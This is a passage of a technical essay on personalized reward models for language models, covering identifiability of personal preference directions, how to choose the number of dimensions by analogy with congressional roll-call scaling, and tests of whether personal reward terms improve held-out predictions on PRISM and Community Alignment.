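Personal directions in a reward model have an advantage over ideal points because they lie in the embedding space, whose axes are fixed as long as the network is frozen. The K-dimensional coordinates are arbitrary, but any change of coordinates R cancels in the product, since (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = Vw_u. If the response pairs differ in enough directions, developers can therefore report each personal direction, the angle between two people's directions, and the difference in reward that a person assigns to two responses. Whether the sizes of those differences can be compared between people is a separate question.

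The subspace spanned by the columns of V is also safe to report. To compare it between runs, a developer can use the matrix that projects any vector onto it,

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Replacing V by VR leaves P unchanged, because R cancels. The subspace is identified only if people's weights vary enough to span all K dimensions. If everyone had the same weights, the choices would determine a single direction, and the other K − 1 would be arbitrary.

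The shared direction needs a little more care, because the choices determine only each person's total and not its split into a shared and a personal part. In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, the penalties decide the split. Write g_u for annotator u's personal direction and ḡ for the average over annotators. For given personal directions, the shared direction s minimizes

λ_pop‖s‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖g_u − s‖²)

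where λ_pop and λ_δ are the strengths of the two penalties. The solution is s = ḡ × λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ). The shared direction therefore points the same way as the average personal direction whenever both penalties are positive, and only its length depends on their strengths. With the settings they used on PRISM and Community Alignment, 0.01 and 10, it is 99.9% of the average.

So "shared" here means average, not unanimous. If 60% of annotators have weight 1 on formality and 40% have weight −1, the shared direction has weight 0.2 on formality, even though the 40% prefer informality. A different mix of annotators could make that weight negative. Anyone reporting a shared direction should therefore describe the annotators.

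A developer shouldn't report a single column of V as a value dimension without stating what fixed the axes. The same applies to statements such as "this annotator has weight 0.8 on dimension 3" and to distances between weight vectors, which change when an axis is stretched. Eldagla and colleagues warn that a suitable R can give a column any cosine with a concept such as helpfulness, positive or negative, although its magnitude can't exceed the cosine between the concept and its projection onto the subspace. This limit doesn't depend on R, so it better measures whether the model has captured the concept.

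Identified quantities can still be poorly estimated. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model separately to two halves of their annotators, the cosine between the two shared directions was only 0.37, but the scores from the two directions on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The directions must differ mainly along dimensions on which the responses in the data hardly vary. Comparing two models' scores on the same response pairs is therefore more informative than comparing their vectors. It is also the only option when developers retrain the network itself, because each run then has its own embedding axes.

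## Choosing the number of dimensions

The researcher has to choose the number of dimensions, K, before applying the restrictions that fix the axes. An extra dimension never worsens the best possible fit to the observed choices, because the model can leave it unused. With enough dimensions, a roll-call model reproduces every vote, including the accidental ones. It is therefore hard to tell whether an improvement in fit reflects structure or noise.

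### One dimension or two in the 105th Senate

Jackman faced this choice with the 105th US Senate, which sat in 1997 and 1998. His data contain 47,739 votes by 100 senators on 486 roll calls. He first fitted a single dimension, and the 90% interval for the discrimination parameter excluded zero for 446 of the roll calls. Most of the other 40 were lopsided, which left little to explain. But five of the 40 took place on April 30, 1998, and four of those concerned the expansion of NATO to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. One of the four was fairly close, at 41 to 59.

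This suggested a second dimension, but with vague priors the data were too weak to determine it. Jackman therefore used two of the NATO votes as reference items. One was on a proposal to delay ratification until the three countries had joined the European Union, and the other was on final passage, which succeeded 80 to 19. His priors put both votes' discrimination parameters close to zero on the first dimension and gave them opposite signs on the second. The other roll calls could all load on either dimension.

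| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,072 | 1,658 |
| Votes classified correctly | 87.78% | 88.62% |
| Log-likelihood | −12,965.14 | −11,844.19 |
| AIC | 28,074 | 27,004 |
| Schwarz criterion, as published | 30,867 | 31,324 |
| Schwarz criterion, counting votes | 37,479 | 41,551 |

The second dimension added 586 parameters and increased the number of correctly classified votes by about 400. Accuracy for Robert Byrd, the senator whose votes the model predicted worst, was 71.13% with or without the second dimension.

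Still, the second dimension was more than noise. Thirty-eight roll calls discriminated on it alone, and 26 of these had not discriminated in the one-dimensional model. Most prominent on the list are votes on trade, especially agricultural trade, including two on "fast track" authority for trade agreements and two on a program to promote American goods abroad. Jackman had given these votes no special prior, so their place on the list does not follow from his assumptions about the NATO votes.

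The last three rows of the table contain information criteria, which add a penalty for parameters to a measure of misfit. If ℓ is the log-likelihood, k the number of parameters and N the sample size, then

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

Schwarz = −2ℓ + k ln N

and lower values are better. The second dimension reduces −2ℓ by 2,241.90, or 3.83 for each extra parameter. That is more than the 2 per parameter that AIC requires, so AIC is lower with two dimensions. The Schwarz criterion, also known as BIC, requires ln N, and its value is lower with one dimension.

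Jackman took N to be the number of senators, since subtracting −2ℓ from the published Schwarz figures and dividing by k gives 4.605, which is ln 100. If N is instead the number of votes, 47,739, the penalty is 10.77 per parameter, and the lead of the one-dimensional model grows from 457 to 4,071. The choice of N does not change the result here, because the criterion would favor two dimensions only if N were below 46, but it could in a closer case.

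Jackman also compares the models with a likelihood ratio test, which has a critical value of 643.42. He gives 1,120.95 as twice the difference in log-likelihood, but this is the difference itself, and the correct figure is 2,241.90. Both numbers are far above the critical value, so the test rejects the one-dimensional model. Jackman warns that the test does not have its usual meaning here, because he used informative priors and did not maximize the likelihood.

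The criteria give different results partly because they have different purposes. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind, while the Schwarz criterion approximates how probable each model is given the data. It is reasonable to conclude that the second dimension exists but is small. Researchers need it to study trade policy but not to rank senators from left to right.

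### Accuracy, baselines and lopsided votes

An accuracy of 88% is less impressive when most votes have a large majority. The scaling in Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* covers all of American history and classifies 88.00% of 15.7 million votes correctly in two dimensions. Predicting that everyone votes with the majority would already get about 66.5% right. The usual correction is the proportional reduction in error:

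PRE = (minority votes − classification errors) / minority votes

A PRE of 0 means the model does no better than the majority rule, and a PRE of 1 means it makes no errors. The aggregate version, APRE, sums the numerator and the denominator over all roll calls before dividing. It is 0.64 for the Voteview scaling.

Averaging the PRE of each roll call can give a very different number from the APRE. If a model makes 5 errors on a 55–45 vote and 3 errors on a 97–3 vote, its accuracy is 96% and its APRE is 40/48 = 0.83. Its average PRE is only 0.44, because the 97–3 vote has a PRE of zero and counts as much as the close one. Jackman reports the average PRE, which rose from 0.524 to 0.561 with the second dimension.

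Accuracy also depends on which lopsided votes the researcher keeps. Jackman dropped roll calls with fewer than three senators on one side. Clinton and colleagues kept all 534 non-unanimous roll calls from the same Senate, 48 more than Jackman. If the one-dimensional model predicted the majority on those 48 votes, its accuracy would rise from 87.8% to about 88.7%, a bigger improvement than Jackman got from adding a dimension.

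The counterpart to a lopsided vote in preference data is a pair in which one response is correct and the other is wrong. Nearly everybody picks the correct one, so the choice reveals almost nothing about how people differ. Because many response pairs have only one annotator, a developer usually can't count a majority for each pair, and the natural baseline is instead a shared reward model with no personal dimensions. If it predicts 65% of choices correctly and a model with personal dimensions predicts 67%, the error falls by 2/35, or about 6%.

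Accuracy ignores how confident the predictions are, so it doesn't improve when a model raises the probability of a correct choice from 55% to 95%. The geometric mean probability of the observed choices does improve. It equals exp(ℓ/N), where ℓ is the log-likelihood and N is the number of votes. For Jackman's models, it rises from 0.762 to 0.780. Confident mistakes lower it sharply, so a few protest votes can affect it noticeably.

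### Why information criteria fail for reward models

The information criteria rest on an approximation that works when the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. In roll-call models the number already grows, because each roll call adds parameters. In personal reward models, counting parameters gives absurd results. PRISM, for example, has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. With 4,096-entry embeddings, one personal dimension adds a column to V and a weight for each person, or 5,596 parameters. Under the Schwarz criterion with N = 27,172, that dimension would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 28,600 to be accepted. Replacing coin flips with perfect predictions would raise it by only 18,800, so the criterion would reject any personal dimension, however strongly people disagreed.

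The count of 5,596 parameters greatly overstates the model's freedom because developers penalize large weights. Calculating the effective number of parameters is possible but awkward. Cross-validation avoids this calculation by fitting the model to some of the choices and testing how well it predicts the rest.

A researcher testing a roll-call model has to hold out individual votes rather than entire roll calls, because the model cannot predict votes on a roll call that has none in the training data. A developer of a reward model can hold out whole response pairs, which is a harder and more relevant test. In both cases, the training data must include some of each person's choices.

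Cross-validation finds how many dimensions the data can support, which may be fewer than the number on which people differ. Suppose people's true weights on a dimension have a variance of 0.25, but each person made so few choices that the estimates have an error variance of 0.5. Ignoring the dimension gives a mean squared error of 0.25 in the weights. Using the raw estimates doubles that error, while shrinking each estimate to a third of its size reduces it to 0.17. A real dimension can therefore look harmful under a weak penalty and useful under a stronger one, so the developer should tune the penalty separately for each K.

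### The dispute over Congress

The best-known estimate for Congress comes from Poole and Rosenthal's *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (1990). They fitted over ten million votes from 1789 to 1985 and concluded that Congress has about one and a half dimensions. One dimension accounted for around 80% of individual votes, and a second added about 3 percentage points. In the Senate, a third added one more percentage point but required 77,479 more parameters.

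Poole and Rosenthal also fitted many more dimensions to three individual Houses. In the House of 1957–58, one dimension correctly classified 78.0% of votes, and a second clearly helped, but further ones did not. In the House of 1981–82, one dimension correctly classified 84.1%, and the second helped only weakly. They chose the House of 1851–52 because it was likely to need many dimensions, as the Whig party was then collapsing over slavery. It showed some evidence of four dimensions, but together these correctly classified only 78% of votes. They concluded that if a few dimensions don't explain voting, hardly any spatial model will.

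Koford (1989), in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting*, objected that one dimension classifies many votes correctly even when voting isn't one-dimensional, because a left–right axis partly predicts any vote that is even slightly related to it. He found that one dimension would still classify 66–75% of votes correctly under several versions of this null hypothesis. Against this baseline, 80% accuracy is only 20–41% of the possible improvement. Koford rescaled several published results this way and found that one dimension succeeded on 25–50% of votes, and that second and third dimensions were important.

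Poole and Rosenthal replied by working out what one dimension should achieve if two dimensions mattered equally. They assumed that legislators were spread evenly over a disk, that votes cut it in all directions, and that nobody made errors. One dimension would then classify 78.9% of votes, close to the 80% they had observed. At first sight this supports Koford. But their two-dimensional model classified only 83.5% of actual votes, so a realistic comparison needs errors too. A vote that fits the two-dimensional pattern has a 78.9% chance of being right in one dimension, and a vote that breaks the pattern has a 21.1% chance of looking right by luck:

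0.835 × 0.789 + 0.165 × 0.211 = 0.694

One dimension did about ten points better than this, so the two dimensions cannot have been equally important under these assumptions. The second dimension also did poorly by itself, correctly classifying 70.8% of votes in the average House, against 84.3% for the first dimension and 66.7% for the majority rule.

This is a good answer to the claim that Congress has two equal dimensions, but a weaker one to the claim that it has one large dimension and several small ones. It also assumes that legislators are spread evenly across the disk, which is not true when parties are polarized. Poole, Rosenthal and Koford (1991) continued the argument in an exchange in which Koford maintained that "much roll call voting in Congress does not fit a single dimension".

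Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes with an Empirical Application*, also found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had, using a model in which the probability of a yea vote is a linear function of the legislator's position. They concluded that issue-specific attributes matter, and that there are too many dimensions for theories built around a single median voter.

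Part of the difference may come from that choice, since a linear model can need several dimensions to describe perfectly one-dimensional voting. Suppose four legislators stand in a line, and three votes separate them at different points:

| Legislator | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Nay | Nay | Nay |
| Center-left | Nay | Nay | Yea |
| Center-right | Nay | Yea | Yea |
| Right | Yea | Yea | Yea |

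One axis with three cutpoints explains all the votes. If we code the votes as zeros and ones, however, the table has rank 3, so a linear model needs three dimensions to reproduce it. Similarly, Brazill and Grofman (2002) note that some factor analyses of American voters found separate pro-Democratic and pro-Republican dimensions, instead of one dimension with strong supporters of each party at opposite ends. The value of K therefore depends on the rule that turns positions into choices, though this doesn't prove that Heckman and Snyder's extra dimensions are artifacts.

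The estimated number of dimensions also depends on which votes the analysis includes. Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016), in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, scaled votes from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area. Voting on individual bills usually followed complex patterns, and the number of dimensions appeared to fall as they pooled more votes. One reason could be that disagreements specific to a bill are too rare in the full record to produce a separate dimension. Small sets of votes also lead to overestimates of K, because the model has little data to fit and each new dimension can absorb noise.

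To test whether votes on different subjects put representatives in the same order, Poole and Rosenthal divided the 1,540 roll calls of the 95th House (1977–78) into four groups of issues, scaled each group separately, and correlated the distances between legislators. Management, welfare and a residual group correlated at around 0.9 with each other, while foreign and defense policy correlated at 0.7–0.8 with the rest. These figures suggest one dominant axis with some real variation by subject. Crespin and Rohde (2010), in *Dimensions, issues, and bills*, later tried a similar division with appropriations bills.

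A model can also represent such variation without adding dimensions. Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, in *Multiple Ideal Points*, keep a common scale but allow a legislator to have different ideal points on different subjects, such as agriculture and defense. Their model estimates which legislators' positions change between subjects, and it pools votes across subjects for those whose positions don't. This option is attractive for preference data because someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history may need two positions on a length dimension rather than a second dimension.

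Agendas can also lower the apparent number of dimensions, and Clinton (2012) warns in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* that nonrandom selection of roll calls can distort the estimated positions.

### How a gap between groups hides other dimensions

Even with an unbiased agenda, a large difference between two groups can make other disagreements very hard to detect. Suppose a legislature has two parties of 50 members. On the first axis, one party sits at −g and the other at g. On the second axis, half of each party sits at −1 and half at 1, so a member's position on this axis is unrelated to party. The lines that divide yeas from nays all pass through the center, with every direction equally common, and members vote without error.

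A member at (g, 1) votes yea if gβ₁ + β₂ is positive. If g|β₁| is larger than |β₂|, each member's vote depends only on their position on the first axis, and the two parties vote as opposing blocs. Otherwise, it depends only on their position on the second axis, and both parties split in half. The best single ordering of the members correctly classifies every choice on the party-line votes and 75% of the choices on the other votes.

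| Party positions | Party-line votes | Accuracy, one dimension | Gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| −3 and 3 | 80% | 94.9% | 5.1 points |
| −10 and 10 | 94% | 98.4% | 1.6 points |

Members disagree on the second axis exactly as much in the last row as in the first. Only the distance between the parties has changed, but a researcher who looked at the last row would probably stop at one dimension. Analyzing one party separately solves the problem. Its members are unanimous on all the party-line votes, so those votes drop out, and the remaining votes divide the party perfectly along the second axis.

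Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, show the same effect under more realistic conditions. They ran 3,600 simulations of a legislature with 101 members and 525 roll calls, varying the true number of dimensions from 1 to 20. Members voted for the option closer to their own position, with some errors, and the parties differed on at most four dimensions. They then analyzed each set of votes with W-NOMINATE, a version of the standard scaling program.

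When the parties did not differ, the program indicated few dimensions only if there were few. But when the party averages were three within-party standard deviations apart on the dimensions that separated them, the results looked like those for the actual postwar Senate whether the true number of dimensions was 1, 4, 7 or 15. Even the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the war, had a gap of about three or four standard deviations.

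A large gap between parties on one dimension can obscure many others. Suppose there are 15 dimensions, and members of the same party have a variance of 1 on each. Two equally large parties are centered at −3 and 3 on one dimension and don't differ on average on the rest. The total variance on the first dimension is 1 + 3² = 10, or 42% of the variance on all 15. Each of the others has only 4%. A researcher who looks for a sharp drop after the first dimension will find one and may dismiss the other 14 as noise.

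Aldrich and colleagues then scaled each party separately. In the simulations, this gave a fair approximation of the true number of dimensions at every level of polarization, although it sometimes missed a dimension. When they scaled all senators together for the years 1945 to 2010, one dimension explained more and more of the voting. Within the parties, there was no such trend, and if anything the number of dimensions rose slightly. The pattern looked more like a simulation with five dimensions and growing polarization than one with a single dimension.

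This is not a formal test, as Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge. Members of one party are also closer together, so the noise in their votes is larger relative to the differences between them. A poor one-dimensional fit within a party could therefore reflect noise instead of extra dimensions, which makes the gain from each further dimension more informative than the level of fit. Party can still predict votes well. Poole and Rosenthal are right that one or two dimensions summarize the record well, but when the parties are far apart, a good summary is weak evidence about how many things legislators disagree on.

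### Ordinary citizens have less structured opinions

Legislators also have reasons to vote along one axis that don't apply to annotators. *Testing Theories of Legislative Voting* (1987) describes a model in which parties build internal coalitions to pass and defeat bills, and voting has a single dimension tied to party even when the bills are drawn at random. Annotators don't trade votes or answer to party leaders, so if tastes for formality and humor go together, it is because the same people happen to have both.

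Survey respondents may therefore be a better guide to annotators. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) used repeated interviews with Americans to divide the variation in their answers on prominent political issues into three parts. A single ideological dimension accounted for about one seventh of the variation. Stable opinions specific to one person and one issue accounted for three sevenths, and instability, meaning changes in people's answers between interviews, accounted for the other three sevenths. Adding a second dimension roughly doubled the share due to ideology.

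These shares translate into prediction accuracy if answers depend on a normally distributed leaning. On a question that splits people evenly, a predictor that accounts for a share R² of the variance in that leaning is correct with probability ½ + arcsin(R)/π.

| What the researcher knows exactly | Share of variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position on one dimension | 1/7 | 62% |
| Positions on two dimensions | 2/7 | 68% |
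| Everything stable about the person's opinion | 4/7 | 77% |

In practice, researchers estimate positions from a few answers, so the improvement over 50% would be smaller. The gap between the second and third rows matters most for reward models. It consists of real, lasting differences between people that two dimensions cannot represent. A few more dimensions would not represent them either if each opinion is unrelated to the others. A low-rank model would treat these differences as noise.

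In *The Structure of Political Choices* (2022), William Marble and Matthew Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from constraint, which is how well those dimensions predict people's choices. Using cross-validation, they found that extra dimensions added little for either politicians or the American public, but that one dimension predicted the public's choices much less well than politicians'. A small K therefore doesn't mean that people's opinions are simple. The small gain from extra dimensions is not easy to reconcile with the doubling that Lauderdale and colleagues found, but the two studies use different questions and measures, and a modest increase in explained variance can disappear when positions are poorly estimated.

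If annotators resemble citizens, a developer should expect a small K, modest gains in accuracy and a lot of disagreement that the model doesn't explain. Only repeated labels can show how much of that unexplained disagreement is stable. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a personal model has captured most of the stable disagreement or only a quarter of it, which is the share the single dimension captures in the survey data.

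### What the 21 categories cover

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) states that 21 categories capture over 89% of preference variation across individuals. This figure is not the share of variance between people that a reward model with K = 21 would explain, although a developer could easily read it that way.

They started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between responses from two language models. For each comparison, they told GPT-4o which response the person had chosen and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons. This produced 4,469 different labels, such as "conciseness". GPT-4o then grouped similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Those 21 categories contain 89% of the labels, although elsewhere the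 paper says that they cover 89% of the dataset.

Neither version measures variance between people, because the method pools everyone's choices and never compares one person's with another's. Suppose clarity decides 90% of comparisons, and everyone wants more of it. Formality decides the other 10%, and half the people want more of it while half want less. A "clarity" label would then account for 90% of the choices but none of the differences between people.

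The most common categories may well be of this kind. Clarity appears in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this partly to the site's mix of models, some of which were much weaker than others. A person who chooses a clear answer from a strong model over a confused one from a weak model reveals little about their personal taste.

The number 21 is not a rank either. It depends on the 1% threshold, which removes any concern rare in the data, even if a few people care about it intensely. The prompt also asked for stylistic reasons, so differences over religion or politics were less likely to appear. On the other hand, the labels always describe wanting more of something, so opposite tastes get separate categories. For example, "concise" and "thoroughness" are both on the list, but they may partly be two ends of one dimension.

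A survey of 50 people supports the labels as plausible explanations. Each person saw 20 comparisons, each with the choice someone else had made, and could select several reasons for that choice. They selected the reason generated for the comparison over 70% of the time, and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the respondents were explaining other people's choices from a list, so the reasons they selected may not be the actual ones.

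The categories are still useful. Training on the comparisons labeled "concise" shortened a model's responses by 60%, and training significantly improved the intended trait for about 40% of the categories. The categories could also help determine how many dimensions people differ on. A developer could score how much the two responses in each pair differ on the 21 traits, link the choices to annotators, and estimate each person's weights on the traits. After correcting for estimation error, the covariance of those weights would show the number of dimensions and how much of the variance in the weights each dimension explains.

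### A procedure for choosing K

For a personal reward model, the lessons from roll calls suggest the following steps:

1. Set aside a final test set, and use it only after choosing K.
2. Fit a shared reward with K = 0, then fit models with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, tuning the penalties separately for each.
3. Compare the models by the log probability they give to held-out choices. Average the gain within each annotator first, then compute its standard error across annotators, because 50 choices by one person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about a population.
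4. Check what gain noise alone would produce. Simulate choices from the fitted model with K dimensions, using the same annotators and response pairs, and fit K and K + 1 dimensions to the simulated data. Repeat this many times. The extra dimension deserves a place only if its gain on the real data exceeds nearly all the simulated gains.
5. Repeat the comparison within large groups, such as annotators from one country or those on one side of the first dimension. If new dimensions appear in several groups, a gap between groups was probably hiding them.
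6. Fit the model to two separate halves of the annotators and compare the subspaces using their projection matrices. A dimension that appears in only one half is not ready for use.
7. Choose the smallest K that passes these checks, and report the results for K − 1 and K + 1 as well.

Step 5 can conflict with step 3, because a dimension that matters within groups may barely improve predictions overall. A developer who only wants better average predictions can leave out such a dimension, but one who wants to know what people disagree about should keep it.

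If K is too small, the model's errors will be correlated across response pairs. The error for each choice is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. If annotators with positive errors on one pair also tend to have positive errors on another, the model is missing something the two pairs have in common. Another warning sign is a group of annotators who have weights near zero but give the same answers when asked twice. They have firm preferences that none of the model's dimensions capture.

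When K is too large, the fit to the training data keeps improving while held-out predictions stop improving or get worse. The extra dimensions change from one random start to the next, or depend on a handful of annotators. The problem is worst for new users, because ten comparisons give some information about two weights but very little about twenty.

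## Testing whether personal differences predict new choices

A reward model with a well-chosen K can fit its training data closely and predict new choices better than the reward model it started from, even if its personal weights are useless.

Memorization is the most familiar reason. Suppose an annotator judges 16 response pairs by flipping a coin, and a developer fits K = 8 weights to the results with V held fixed. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, there is a 50% chance that some set of weights reproduces all 16 choices, as long as the pairs have no special alignment. Those weights will be right only half the time, on average, on the next 16 pairs, so testing on held-out choices can reveal the problem.

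Held-out accuracy can still mislead. Fitting the shared direction to a new dataset can improve predictions for everyone, and a developer who sees only the total improvement may credit it to personalization. A feature unrelated to preference, such as formatting, may also indicate which response won, and it predicts the winner just as well in held-out pairs.

### Isolating the personal part

Several comparisons help to separate what the personal terms contribute from everything else:

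| Comparison | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|
| Full model against the shared direction alone | Whether the personal terms improve predictions |
| A person's own direction against another person's | Whether the direction contains information about that person |
| Accuracy on held-out prompts, not just held-out pairs | Whether the model has memorized particular responses |
| Accuracy for new annotators | Whether V and the shared direction work for people outside the training data |
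| Several random starts and data splits | How much the results vary by chance |
| Data with a planted personal signal | Whether the method could have found a difference |

A person's own estimated direction can predict their choices better than another person's does, but worse than the shared direction. In the earlier example, where the weights had a variance of 0.25 and the estimates had an error variance of 0.5, a person's own estimate had a mean squared error of 0.5, against 0.25 for the average. Using another person's estimate gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, because both people's departures from the average add to the error. The personal estimates therefore contain information about the person, even though the average predicts better than the unshrunk estimates do.

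Holding out whole prompts matters most when people choose among several responses. If someone picks A from four options, the choice yields three pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. A developer who trains on two of these pairs and tests on the third has already shown the model that the person chose A.

### No personal gain on two datasets of real people

Eldagla and colleagues ran these comparisons on PRISM and Community Alignment. From Community Alignment they took English-language preference pairs from 200 annotators, each of whom had judged at least 50 pairs (the median was 225). They held out entire conversation turns and fitted models with ranks from 1 to 20, using five random seeds for each.

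Skywork, the reward model that supplied the embeddings, correctly predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and the fitted model did 3.0 percentage points better. Setting all the personal terms to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. On about 9,000 held-out pairs, the fitted model therefore made roughly 270 more correct predictions than Skywork, and removing the personal terms reduced that number by about six.

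A heavy penalty on the personal terms could have caused this result, so they tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The personal terms didn't improve predictions at any of these strengths. They also didn't help for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs each. On PRISM, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for Skywork, but a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than someone else's did.

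They also fitted *LoRe* to the same Community Alignment data. With five or more basis rewards, it predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, 3.2 points worse than Skywork. With a single basis reward, it nearly matched Skywork, so the additional ones mostly allowed it to memorize the training choices. This version of *LoRe* had no penalty for departing from the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues considered this the most favorable setting, but a different kind of penalty might have reduced the memorization.

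For the test on new annotators, they fitted the model to 140 people, froze V and the shared direction, and estimated personal weights for the other 60:

| Comparisons per new person | Shared direction alone | With personal weights | Difference in points (± standard deviation over three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
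| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to five comparisons made predictions worse on average, but the drop is about as large as its spread. With only three seeds, none of the four differences would be significant in a t-test. Still, there is no sign of improvement even with 50 comparisons. Ten or 20 comparisons may be enough to estimate a few weights, but the estimates are of little use if they don't improve predictions.

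The shared direction, by contrast, predicted choices as well for the new annotators as for the original ones. It transferred less well between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than Skywork did.

Personal directions from ten random starts had an average cosine of 0.9998, but they were almost identical to the shared direction, which was equally stable. The high cosine therefore doesn't show that individual tastes are stable. To test that, a developer should subtract the shared direction and check whether the remaining personal departures are stable across seeds.

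Training length also affected how stable the shared directions appeared. After 1,500 steps, the directions from different starts had an average cosine of only 0.82, which made it look as if the model had several solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average cosine was 0.9999, though accuracy had risen by only 0.2 points.

### Could the method have found a difference?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect personal differences at all, using their 60 artificial personas, each with likes and dislikes among ten traits. All the personas judged pairs from a common pool of 1,200 responses. If each persona had judged responses written for it, a single shared direction could have separated the tailored responses from the rest, and the method could have passed the test without personalization.

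In one run, Skywork predicted 48% of choices correctly, a single shared direction predicted 52%, and a persona's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a persona's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another persona's. On the two real datasets, this difference was about zero.

These artificial choices are much easier to predict than real ones, because the personas never chose at random and the researchers dropped pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent. Even so, only about half of the recovered directions were closest to the true direction of the persona they came from. A direction can therefore predict choices well without identifying who made them, presumably because some personas have similar tastes.

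Eldagla and colleagues then added an artificial signal to PRISM's own embeddings. They picked a direction and replaced the component of each embedding difference along it with an artificial one, so that one group of people always preferred the response that was higher in this direction and another group always preferred the lower one. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. In the same experiment, predictions from a person's own direction were right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for a single direction shared by everyone.

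PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong, simple difference. But the planted component was half as long as a typical embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of an embedding difference along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of its length, so the planted one was about 32 times the usual size. The only other reported strength was eight times larger. It would be more informative to plant weaker and weaker signals until the method missed them, because real differences below that level could go unnoticed.

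The null result has other limits. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person as the Community Alignment sample, and all the embeddings came from one reward model, Skywork. Skywork gives a response the same score whoever is judging it, so its training may have discarded features on which people disagree, and another network might preserve them.

### How brackets produced 98% accuracy

Bose and colleagues reported a large gain in accuracy on PRISM from modeling personal differences. Averaged over 20 random splits, *LoRe* predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a shared reward. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, held-out accuracy was about 98%.

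The cause was a formatting error. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the network inside brackets and quotation marks. The model could predict a choice just by detecting the brackets. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. They report that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error also affected the published figures.

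Testing on new splits or new annotators would not have exposed this error, because the brackets appeared in every pair. Removing the personal terms would have been a useful check, since accuracy would presumably have stayed near 98%. Another warning sign was that all of *LoRe*'s basis rewards converged on the same direction. Developers can also try to predict the winner from superficial features alone. In Community Alignment, for example, choosing the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time, so length barely predicted the winner.

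Overlap between training and test data is a more common kind of leakage. Chen and colleagues found it in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images. About 58% of the test pairs in the second version also appear in the first version's training or validation data. Their *PAL* model, trained on the first version, was right on 79% of the overlapping pairs but only 70% of the others. A model trained on the second version was right on 69% of the overlapping pairs, so those pairs were not easier in themselves.

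### Reported gains from personalization

Other researchers do report gains on real data. *LoRe* is not the only model with favorable results on PRISM, and the formatting error does not explain all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes a model that represents each person by a probability distribution, so that it can rely less on uncertain estimates. Its results, together with one from Chen and colleagues, show how much the gain depends on where the personal differences come from:

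| Data and model | Source of the differences | Shared reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image choices with color filters, *PAL* | Added by the researchers | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| PersonalLLM, variational model | Simulated from ten reward models | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Reddit summaries, variational model | Real annotators | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM, variational model | Real annotators | 60.1% | 61.8% |
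| PRISM, *PAL* | Real annotators | 60.1% | 60.8% |
| PRISM, *LoRe* | Real annotators | 60.1% | 60.0% |

The gain of 1.7 points on PRISM is large compared with the variation across five seeds, which also varied the data split. The standard deviations were 0.5 points for the shared reward and 0.3 for the variational model. The gain was almost as large for new annotators, at 1.4 points.

However, the variational model differs from the shared reward in its training loss as well as its personal weights. Its loss gives less influence to uncertain predictions. When the researchers replaced this loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and left the rest of the model unchanged, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward. The gain may therefore come partly or wholly from the training loss. The model computes a person's weights from a small set of that person's earlier choices,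 so a simple, direct test would be to substitute another person's choices. If the model predicted just as well, the gain would not come from personal differences. The reported comparisons include neither this test nor one with the personal terms removed.

Chen and colleagues also got their largest gains from differences that they or others had built into the data, such as the color filters and the preferences for long or short summaries. On the original Pick-a-Pic choices, *PAL* beat the previous best model even with K = 1, which gives everyone the same reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data contain few personal differences because strict instructions told annotators to apply the developer's criteria instead of their own, and because a small share of the annotators made most of the choices.

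### Popularity against a political map

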